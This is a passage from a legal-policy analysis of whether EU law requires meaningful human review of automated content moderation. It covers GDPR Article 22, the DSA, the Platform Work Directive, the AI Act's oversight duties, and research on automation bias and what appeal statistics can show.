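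A removal that falls under Article 22 can still be lawful if one of the exceptions applies and the platform provides the safeguards that go with it. A platform could reasonably let software delete obvious spam without human review and assign its reviewers to appeals.

The Court of Justice might interpret "solely" the same way in the DSA's appeal rule. A company would then usually breach the rule if its staff confirmed the software's recommendation on a complaint within seconds, and checking a sample of complaint decisions afterwards would not satisfy the rule either. That interpretation would count against Griffin and Stallman's view that experts need only supervise the system. One reason for caution is that the appeal rule has no exceptions. A broad meaning of "solely" leaves a company some options under the GDPR, but under the DSA it would make more complaint decisions unlawful.

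### Whether a removal is significant enough

Most post removals probably have too little effect on people for Article 22 to apply. Under the 2018 guidance, the effects must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". The decision must have the potential to significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, to lead to exclusion or discrimination. The guidance gives cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect.

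There is therefore a good argument that closing an account meets the condition, because it normally ends the user's contract with the platform. It may also cut a person off from customers, friends or an audience. In its 2025 draft, the EDPB considered it likely that suspensions for abusive behaviour may significantly affect people's rights. For single posts, it called it only "possible" that some removals of allegedly illegal content could significantly affect the uploader.

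So Article 22 can apply to a removal in one situation and not in another. It probably does not apply if the Lisbon performer loses one greeting to a friend, but it might if the post announced tonight's show and the performer lives on ticket sales. The software that deletes the post cannot easily distinguish these situations, so a cautious platform has to treat many removals as if they were significant. A decision to leave a post up can be just as significant, for instance when software rejects a report from someone whose intimate pictures are circulating without consent.

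Courts have applied Article 22 to measures short of a ban. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student with a paid X account, criticised the European Commission in a post. X then shadowbanned him, hiding his account from search suggestions without telling him, according to Golunova (2024), in *[NL] District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* reports that X's lawyers confirmed in January 2024 that his posts about the proposed law on child sexual abuse material had triggered a restriction, and that X had reversed it after an internal review.

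Mekić won two cases against X in July 2024. In one, the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached the DSA by restricting him without a statement of reasons and failing to designate a contact point for users. In the other, which Pinsent Masons describes, the court relied on Article 22 and the GDPR's right of access to personal data. It ordered X to explain the automated decision that led to the shadowban, including its "reputation scores" and a system called Guano that tracks actions taken on an account. X had a month to comply and faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it was late.

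X received this order despite the internal review, which fits the view that a human who steps in later does not make the original decision any less automated. The effect also need not be financial. Mekić valued the paid service he had lost at $1.87.

A court in Ghent, Belgium, reached a similar result against Meta. According to IRIS Merlin, the court found a shadowban unlawful and in breach of Article 22(3), which contains the right to human intervention. That paragraph covers decisions under the contract and consent exceptions, so the court evidently regarded the shadowban as solely automated and serious enough to fall under Article 22. Meta had also failed to disclose that it used automated decision-making, how this worked and what the consequences were, according to *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

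Both cases concerned continuing restrictions on an account, which are easier to call significant than the loss of a single post. The Ghent court also stressed that its judgment does not automatically apply to other breaches of Facebook's rules.

### What the data protection authorities changed in 2026

If Article 22 covers many automated removals, platforms need an exception for them. The obvious one is for automated decisions that a law authorises. One of the contested points in the EDPB's guidelines is whether the DSA is such a law.

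Under the EDPB's 2025 draft, a platform that searches for illegal content on its own initiative, which Article 7 DSA protects from a loss of immunity, would have to check whether any exception applied. For platforms acting on a notice, the EDPB already accepted that the DSA authorises automated decisions and contains suitable safeguards. It noted that the DSA requires platforms to disclose their use of automated means, which implies that they may use them.

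In its draft, the EDPB welcomed the requirement of qualified staff for appeals under Article 20 DSA and added that a complaint does not affect the user's rights under the GDPR. A user can therefore complain to the platform and also demand an explanation under data protection law, as Mekić did. The EDPB did not say what the staff must be qualified in, and it considered the interpretation of the DSA a matter for the DSA's regulators and the courts.

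Article 23 DSA requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and an assessment of each case. In the draft, the EDPB thought that these safeguards would "allow avoiding the adoption of automated decisions". That seems optimistic, because Article 23 does not mention human involvement, and software can count strikes and send warnings on its own.

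The consultation drew 33 replies, more than half of them from companies and business associations. In its report on the replies, the EDPB (2026) records concerns about applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content, to advertising and to recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. One respondent warned that strict rules on sensitive data could hinder the removal of illegal and harmful posts. This is a serious practical concern because a classifier for religious hatred has to process posts about religion, many of which reveal their writers' beliefs.

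Civil society organisations mostly wanted more protection, particularly for children and against profiling. EDRi (2025) focused partly on advertising and argued that the combined rules could encourage platforms to rely less on profile-based targeting. Neither side's main demands would have settled how much a moderator must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

The EDPB adopted the final version on 17 September 2026 and announced it four days later. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) keep the draft's structure, but the consultation report lists several changes that help platforms:

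- The draft had said that efforts to find illegal content should, as far as possible, involve no personal data. The final text acknowledges that processing such data is often necessary to detect it.
- A new paragraph clarifies the legal basis for searches on a platform's own initiative.
- The section on notices now recognises content moderation as a matter of "substantial public interest", subject through the DSA to suitable safeguards under Article 22.
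- A footnote in the section on advertising responds to the criticism that the EDPB read Article 22 too broadly.

The recognition of a substantial public interest is probably the most important of these, because Article 22(4) uses the same words for sensitive data. This recognition gives platforms a much better argument for letting software act alone on posts that reveal someone's religion or sexual orientation. The EDPB's non-exhaustive list of changes does not mention the passage on reviewers who draw strongly on a recommendation.

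The reasoning about safeguards is less convincing. The consultation report refers to the duties of diligence and disclosure in Article 16(6) DSA, but neither amounts to the human intervention that recital 71 of the GDPR calls for. The DSA requires human intervention only in its appeal rule. If every complaint reaches a person, there is a good case that the DSA has suitable safeguards, and platforms can let software make the first decision. If Griffin and Stallman are right that a complainant may never reach a person, that case is much weaker. The appeal rule also exempts small platforms and does not cover hosting services that are not platforms, so their users may have no right under the DSA to reach a person.

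The law is also less clear for lawful posts that break a platform's own rules. The changed passage is about notices of illegal content. The DSA requires a platform to disclose that it uses software to enforce a private ban on nudity, but it is hard to argue that this duty authorises the practice. A platform would more naturally rely on the contract exception and argue that it needs automated moderation to provide the service. It would then have to offer human intervention under Article 22(3), which the Ghent court found Meta had breached.

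### The proposed rewording of Article 22

The European Commission wants to widen the contract exception. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that includes changes to the GDPR. The new Article 22 would begin by stating when an organisation may take automated decisions, rather than with a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

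EDRi (2026) objected that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change may matter less than EDRi suggests, since software could still decide alone only in the listed cases. The new wording on contracts matters more. At present, someone can argue that a platform does not need to let software close accounts alone, because it could employ people to do it. Under the proposal, that argument would fail, at least in its simple form. But the proposal would not define "solely", so it would not change the result for any of the three reviewers.

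Governments in the Council seemed reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. On 20 February 2026, the presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise appeared to drop the structural changes, and welcomed this.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of the rules. The German news site netzpolitik.org criticised the position under the headline *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), or "more AI training, less data protection". White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council now has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according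 to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, so the Commission's version of Article 22 could still return in some form.

A separate law with a similar name, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the EU's AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). Article 22 GDPR will keep its present wording unless the Council and Parliament agree to change it.

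## What other EU laws require the human to know and be able to do

Article 22 GDPR does not specify what a reviewer must be capable of, which is left to guidance and case law. EU law is more specific in three other fields. A 2024 directive on people who work through apps lists what those overseeing the software need, including protection from dismissal. The AI Act lists what overseers must be able to understand and stop. A 2022 judgment on air passengers' data sets out how officials must check automated flags of suspicious passengers. None of these governs ordinary decisions about posts, but a legislator could borrow from all three.

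### Couriers and drivers

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that use software to organise paid work. The software may assign jobs, set pay or close a worker's account. Its Article 10 deals with human oversight and its Article 11 with human review.

Under Article 10, a company must have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions that its software takes or supports. These people must have the "competence, training and authority" to do the job, which includes overriding the software. The company may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing it. The DSA contains no such protection for moderators.

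At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how these decisions affect workers and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed somebody's rights, it must prevent such decisions in the future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". In Baum and Laux's terms, this person is a gate. Most of the other duties apply whether the software takes a decision or only supports one, so a company cannot avoid them by adding someone who confirms the result. That removes much of the argument over the word "solely".

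The directive does not define human oversight or human review. It requires overseers to have competence and training, but Article 10(5) sets no qualifications for the "human being" who closes an account. The DSA's appeal rule has the same weakness. If that person approved every closure without reading it, though, a court might well find that the software had taken the decisions.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and to a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to discuss the reasons with them. The company must give a worker who loses an account written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also request a review, and the company must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of having taken it, or pay compensation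 if it cannot. Because one deadline runs from the request and the other from the decision, a driver who requests a review ten days after a suspension may get the reply ten days after the deadline for correcting it.

Article 11 is headed "Human review", but none of its sentences requires a person to conduct the review. The heading is a good reason to read the article as requiring one. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), which summarises a Commission statement, describes the right as "access to human review of significant decisions".

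Data protection authorities enforce these articles as far as they concern personal data, and can impose fines of up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

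### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had written parts of the directive into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France's labour minister had already said that France would be late.

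Trade unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver).

The delay matters because people generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has transposed it. If software closes a Berlin driver's account, the driver cannot yet invoke Article 10(5) against the company. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the driver can still use the GDPR. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing a directive on whistle-blowers late.

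### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their use. Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops a system. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
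- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The wording is close to that of the rules for couriers and drivers, but it does not protect the people doing the oversight from dismissal. A platform that builds its own software would be both provider and deployer.

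For most systems, neither article requires a person to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace Article 14 back to a 2020 Commission white paper that listed several forms of oversight. These ranged from human approval of each output before it takes effect to built-in limits beyond which the system hands the decision to a human. Article 14 does not prescribe any one of these forms for high-risk systems in general.

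### Why content moderation is not on the list

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Judging users' posts is not among them, and the act does not explain why. The most likely reason is that the DSA already regulated platforms. Under recital 118, AI built into very large platforms is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, and platforms that follow those rules are presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act unless significant new risks emerge.

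That reason is only partly convincing. The DSA's risk-management rules do not apply to smaller platforms, and the DSA has no equivalent to the AI Act's Article 14, which lists what an overseer must be able to do.

Annex III does include software that monitors and evaluates workers, so if a platform uses AI to score moderators on how often they agree with its classifier, the scoring tool may be high-risk while the classifier is not. Similarly, a freelance moderator who gets work through an app may be entitled to have a human decide whether to close their account, but the DSA gives no such right to the users whose accounts that moderator reviews.

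One duty in the AI Act does apply to moderation software. Article 4, on "AI literacy", covers staff who operate any AI system. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures "to support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee any specific level. The legislators explain in the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that a stricter duty did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but Parliament insisted on keeping a version of it. A short course on the classifier's typical mistakes would probably satisfy the amended duty.

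### New dates and an unfinished standard

The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed these rules without changing the wording of either article or of Annex III. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

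The legislators said the burden on companies came partly from "the delayed preparation of standards". A harmonised standard turns a legal duty into technical steps, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one that covers human oversight, logging and transparency, but had not finished it when the legislators agreed the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the dates were changed partly so that standards would be ready in time.

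There is no guarantee that they will be. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Without guidelines or a standard, a company has to decide for itself how much competence is "necessary".

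### How officials must review a match in passenger data

The Court of Justice looked more closely at the human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (Case C-817/19, June 2022). Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit that searches for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Software compares the data with databases and preset criteria. Before the unit passes a match to the police or another authority, someone must review it individually "by non-automated means".

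The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people whom the software had matched turned out, after this review, to be false positives. Without a reviewer, the units would have passed all of them on. The Court upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading:

- Reviewers need clear, precise rules and objective criteria. These must help them check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in a relevant crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates.
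- If the review does not produce reasonable grounds for suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.
- The unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The authority that receives a match must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's result to the software's.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review. It was concerned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had produced a match, which would make the match hard to review and hard to challenge in court.

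The judgment is much more specific than the AI Act about what the reviewers must look for and what happens when they disagree with the software's result, but it does not state what qualifications they need.

### A moderator and an Arabic-language post

Suppose a nurse in Lyon, whose family lives in Sudan, posts a clip of militia fighters entering a town. The caption, in Sudanese Arabic, names the militia, calls a cousin who died there a *shahid*, and ends with a sarcastic welcome to the "liberators". A classifier flags the post as support for a violent group. *Shahid* is usually translated as "martyr", but many Arabic speakers use it for civilians who die in a war or an accident. A moderator has to decide whether the nurse is praising the militia.

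The duty of competence would transfer easily, and would be demanding. The moderator would have to read the dialect, recognise the militia's symbols and slogans, and know the platform's rule on violent groups. General fluency in Arabic might not be enough to catch the sarcasm. The staffing figures the DSA requires cover only official EU languages, so they would not show whether a platform employs anyone who reads the dialect.

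Article 14's duty to understand the software would require the platform to tell moderators if tests show that the classifier often reacts to *shahid* and does worse on dialect than on standard Arabic. To reduce automation bias, the platform could hide the classifier's score until the moderator has recorded a first opinion.

The power to override the software would also transfer, as would protection for moderators who use that power. The protection would need a limit, because a platform must be able to retrain or remove a moderator who keeps clearing real propaganda. The platform could assess moderators on cases where specialists have agreed on the right answer, rather than on how often the moderators agree with the classifier.

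A platform could take the written criteria from the passenger-data judgment. For this post, the criteria might be whether the caption praises, mourns or reports, whether the account has links to the militia, and whether the post calls for violence. The moderator would record the answers, and no automated system could delete the post again on the same grounds. Somebody who compares many flags would have to do the check for discrimination.

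Other duties are hard to apply to content moderation. An individual moderator should not be able to stop a classifier that serves the whole platform. A duty manager should have that power, and might use it on a night when the classifier deletes hundreds of posts about the same town. The evaluation held every two years with workers' representatives has no obvious equivalent for users, because they rarely have a body that represents them.

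Requiring a human to decide every removal, as Article 10(5) does for workers' accounts, would be the hardest rule to apply. Terrorist videos would stay online until a reviewer checked them, and platforms make far more decisions about posts than about accounts. The rule would suit account closures better, because someone who loses an account can lose their income, as a courier does. A moderator's power to override the software would not help against a one-hour removal order for the nurse's clip.

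The limits on self-learning systems would apply only partly to platforms. The Court was considering state surveillance of air passengers, most of whom are not suspected of anything, under a directive that requires criteria to be set in advance. A platform could have people approve each new version of its classifier, which would stop the software from changing its own criteria unchecked. Explaining why a large model flagged a particular caption would be much harder.

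### What the duties would cost

Suppose a platform receives 50,000 flags on Arabic-language posts about armed conflicts in three months, and each moderator again spends 360 hours reviewing in that time. These figures and the review times below are invented.

| What the platform provides | Review hours in three months | Full-time moderators |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-second glance at each post | 208 | Fewer than 1 |
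| Five minutes to watch the clip and read the thread | 4,167 | 12 |
| The same, plus two minutes to record reasons | 5,833 | 16 |
| The same, plus a second person who spends five minutes on each proposed removal (half the flags) | 7,917 | 22 |
| One moderator on duty at all hours for each of five dialect groups | 10,080 | 28 |

The last row does not depend on the number of flags. A week has 168 hours and a moderator reviews for 30, so each dialect group needs 5.6 people even in a quiet week. A platform could avoid most of this staffing by letting doubtful posts wait for a daily eight-hour shift. Covering the five groups would then take about nine people, and the number of flags would again determine the staffing. But the platform would have to either leave posts online in the meantime and risk spreading propaganda, or hide them and disadvantage the nurse.

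At an assumed €50,000 each, 28 moderators would cost €1.4 million a year. A very large platform could afford that, though it would face similar costs for other languages and conflicts. A small forum would probably delete anything its classifier flagged because it couldn't afford the moderators. An override button, a hidden score and a rule against punishing honest disagreement would cost little, so the case for requiring them is much stronger.

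### Whether the AI Act expects too much

The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities". The overseer has to monitor the system, detect problems, interpret its output, intervene, and decide when to stop it. People often cannot or do not want to do this with complex software, and Schwemer and Koivisto fear that oversight will become "an empty shell". Griesel and Matschak, writing about the draft act, found it unclear how such demanding rules could work for software that companies use because it saves money by deciding on its own.

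Part of this objection is easy to answer. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, qualifies every item with "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not require one person to do everything. In the Sudanese case, a moderator could read the caption, an analyst could track the classifier's errors by language, and a duty manager could control the stop button, without any of them needing unusual abilities.

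The objection is stronger where the problem lies in the software or in human psychology. Training cannot make a moderator understand the limits of a model that its own developers cannot fully explain. People who are aware of automation bias may also be unable to resist it, and experiments are needed to test whether awareness helps.

Overseers also need enough time, which the AI Act hardly addresses. Article 26(2) requires "necessary support" for overseers, and the Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources", but neither sets a minimum time for a decision. If the platform allowed only fifteen seconds for a thirty-second clip, a moderator would have to trust the flag on the nurse's post even if they could read Sudanese Arabic, knew the classifier's weaknesses and had full authority to overrule it.

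## Whether human reviewers correct automated errors

Giving human reviewers time, training and authority is worthwhile only if reviewers who have them catch the software's mistakes. Every version of the human-in-the-loop principle that relies on human review for accuracy depends on the assumption that they do. Much of the research testing this assumption comes from fields other than content moderation, such as lending, policing and criminal justice.

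### Automation bias

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, a moderator might delete the Lyon nurse's post because the classifier flagged it, although the caption makes it plain that the nurse is mourning a cousin. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a moderator watching a livestream overlooks a threat that the software missed.

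Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews the evidence and reports that even experts are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. The bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. This casts doubt on Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers remaining aware of the bias. Explanations of the output don't reliably help either, and in some of the studies Green cites, they led people to trust wrong recommendations more. A platform that highlights the word *shahid* to explain why it flagged a post could therefore make a moderator more likely to confirm a mistaken flag.

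People also reject good advice. According to Green, American judges often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. So even if a platform shows a regulator that its reviewers often disagree with its software, those reviewers may be making its decisions worse.

Results also vary between tasks. According to a study Green cites, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. The officials in the passenger-data case rejected most of the automated matches, possibly because they could check them against other information. Their rejection rate does not measure how many genuine suspects they also rejected.

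### Adjusting an algorithm's predictions

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people improve a result when they can change it. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles with nine characteristics, such as the pupil's favourite subject and the family's socio-economic status. For each set of five profiles, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average.

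The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to a group that had to accept the estimates and 184 to a group that could adjust them. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accurate predictions.

| | Had to accept the estimate | Could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their own predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

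The people who could adjust the estimates were more confident and slightly less accurate. They changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they did not simply accept them, but they corrected large errors less often than small ones. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Their changes to the worst estimates were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles against 11.3. When they changed an estimate, they moved it less if it came from the algorithm than if it came from another person, which is consistent with automation bias.

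The loss of accuracy was small, about 3 per cent, and the task was harder in one respect than most moderation. Participants saw the same nine characteristics as the model and received no feedback. A pupil with a strong profile who did badly in the test looked like any other strong pupil, so participants could not easily have spotted the largest errors. A moderator who can open the thread, watch the whole clip and look at the account has a better chance of spotting errors, so the experiment more closely matches the work of a moderator who sees only what the classifier saw. Sele and Chugunova write in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) that the result probably depends on the software's reliability, the reviewer's expertise and the information the reviewer can use.

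*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Some received the advice before making their own judgment and others afterwards. Wrong advice affected the judgments, particularly when it came first. This supports hiding a classifier's score until the moderator has recorded an opinion.

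### Loan officers who can overrule the software

Experiments with students do not show how experienced staff behave in an organisation that expects them to use their judgment. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examined consumer lending in Germany through a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' software gives each loan application a green, red or yellow light. Front-desk advisers generally approve green applications and reject red ones. A yellow light means the software cannot decide, and a risk analyst then reassesses the application, largely independently of the recommendation.

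Staff can also take a case out of the automated process. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system could not account for it and treated him as having no income. Züger and colleagues call this kind of intervention "special case handling" and add it to the purposes of human involvement that Crootof and colleagues listed. The Lisbon performer's greeting is a similar case, since the rule against insults made no exception for insults between friends.

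The same freedom can hurt customers. In another example from the interviews, a credit department turned down a creditworthy applicant because the bank had once lost money on a different company in the same industry.

How well staff could do this work depended partly on whether they understood the software. Some employees called it AI when it actually followed fixed rules set by management, and even people closely involved in lending overestimated what it could do. Bonuses and the consequences of a mistake also affected the work. An employee who expects trouble after a wrong decision may examine the case for longer, but may also be less willing to depart from the recommendation. A platform moderator learns to confirm flags if restoring a post that later causes a scandal leads to a warning and confirming a wrong flag does not.

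Züger and colleagues did not measure whether the loan officers' decisions were better than the software's. Bank employees also have an interest in believing that their judgment is indispensable. The study is more useful as a guide to what helps or hinders a reviewer than as evidence that reviewers correct the software's errors.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concludes from the research that if people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to do so gives false reassurance. Officials can then adopt flawed software and point to the human as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who used the software rather than the managers who chose it.

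Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing. The court required that judges keep their discretion and see a list of concerns about the tool. Green objects that the court gave judges contradictory guidance by praising the scores as reliable while warning that they might be wrong. He argues that if software needs frequent correction, its owner should improve it or stop using it. He would also require agencies to justify an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

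This argument challenges a central claim of the 2017 Communication, that human involvement is especially important where error rates are high. Green sees a high error rate as a reason to fix or withdraw the classifier. The Court of Justice took a similar position on copyright filters, holding that they must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, regardless of any later complaints procedure.

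The evidence may be more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. Those staff had a caller's account of the family, whereas the students in Zurich had only the model's data.

Another reply is that oversight fails when people lack what they need for it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The Zurich participants had the power and a financial motive, but arguably not the knowledge. This diagnosis is helpful, but it can also excuse any failure, since one can always say that some condition was missing. A legislator would need evidence that a platform can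 meet all four conditions for thousands of moderators under ordinary working conditions.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, accepts that the act rests on problematic assumptions about human judgment but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. That seems right for platforms. A welfare office can go back to deciding cases without an algorithm, but a large platform cannot have people read everything. If a classifier performs poorly, the platform can still stop it from deleting posts automatically and use it only to sort the queue. Green's argument is therefore much more persuasive against rules that treat the presence of a reviewer as sufficient than against rules that require a platform to test what its reviewers achieve.

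### What the appeal figures measure

The large number of content moderation decisions reversed under the DSA does not necessarily show that human reviewers correct automated errors. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, so about 30 per cent of the complaints succeeded.

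These figures are good evidence that complaining is worthwhile, but they do not show that people corrected 50 million automated errors. Users can contest moderators' decisions as well as automated ones, and it is disputed whether a person must take part in handling each complaint. A reversal could mean that a person corrected the software, one person corrected another, or the software changed its result after new information.

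The 30 per cent also does not measure the platforms' overall error rate, because only some users complain. Suppose that a platform removes a million posts, users contest 10,000 of the removals and the platform reverses 3,000, or 30 per cent of those contested. If every reversal was right and there were no other mistakes, the platform got 0.3 per cent of all its removals wrong. The error rate would be 30 per cent if the uncontested removals were wrong as often as the contested ones.

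Nor does the rate show how many of the contested decisions were wrong, since the person who hears the complaint may also make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of contested decisions that were wrong, *s* the share of those that the platform reverses, and *t* the share of correct decisions that it reverses by mistake. The reversal rate is then

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *t*.

Very different platforms can arrive at the same figure, as these invented examples show:

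| Contested decisions that were wrong (*p*) | Wrong decisions reversed (*s*) | Correct decisions reversed (*t*) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |

In the last row, the platform leaves half of its wrongful decisions in place after a complaint. A low reversal rate can be equally misleading, because a reviewer who confirms every decision has a reversal rate of zero.

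The reversal rate also depends on how easy it is to complain. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify complaints about moderation on Facebook and Instagram within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If more people with weak cases then complain, Meta's reversal rate will fall even if its moderation stays the same.

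Decisions by out-of-court bodies are a better check because they come from outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, 2026). Users' overall success rate there is less informative because it includes many default decisions, made when the platform did not send the content (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026).

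Platforms' own reports have become easier to compare. The first ones to follow a common EU template appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission. The template breaks down complaints and their outcomes by type of content, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. A regulator could combine this data with the staffing figures for each language to check, for example, whether a platform with very few Slovak-speaking reviewers reverses unusually few decisions in Slovakia. A low reversal rate might mean that the platform's moderation there is excellent or that its reviewers do not understand the complaints. The staffing figures do not show how long each reviewer has for a post.

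To find out, the platform would have to draw a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody contested, and have specialists decide the same cases without knowing the original outcome. It could then compare the specialists' answers with those of the software alone, the reviewer alone, and the two together.

### Time and working conditions

Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). FRA's interviewees described moderators who had 10 to 20 seconds per post. Most adults can read about 60 words in 15 seconds, which is enough for the Lisbon performer's greeting but not for the conversation that shows the two people are friends.

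Too little time therefore reduces moderators' accuracy most on the posts for which the Commission wanted human review, and hardly affects it on obvious spam. Average accuracy across all posts could look acceptable even if reviewers did little better than chance on satire, war footage or reclaimed insults.

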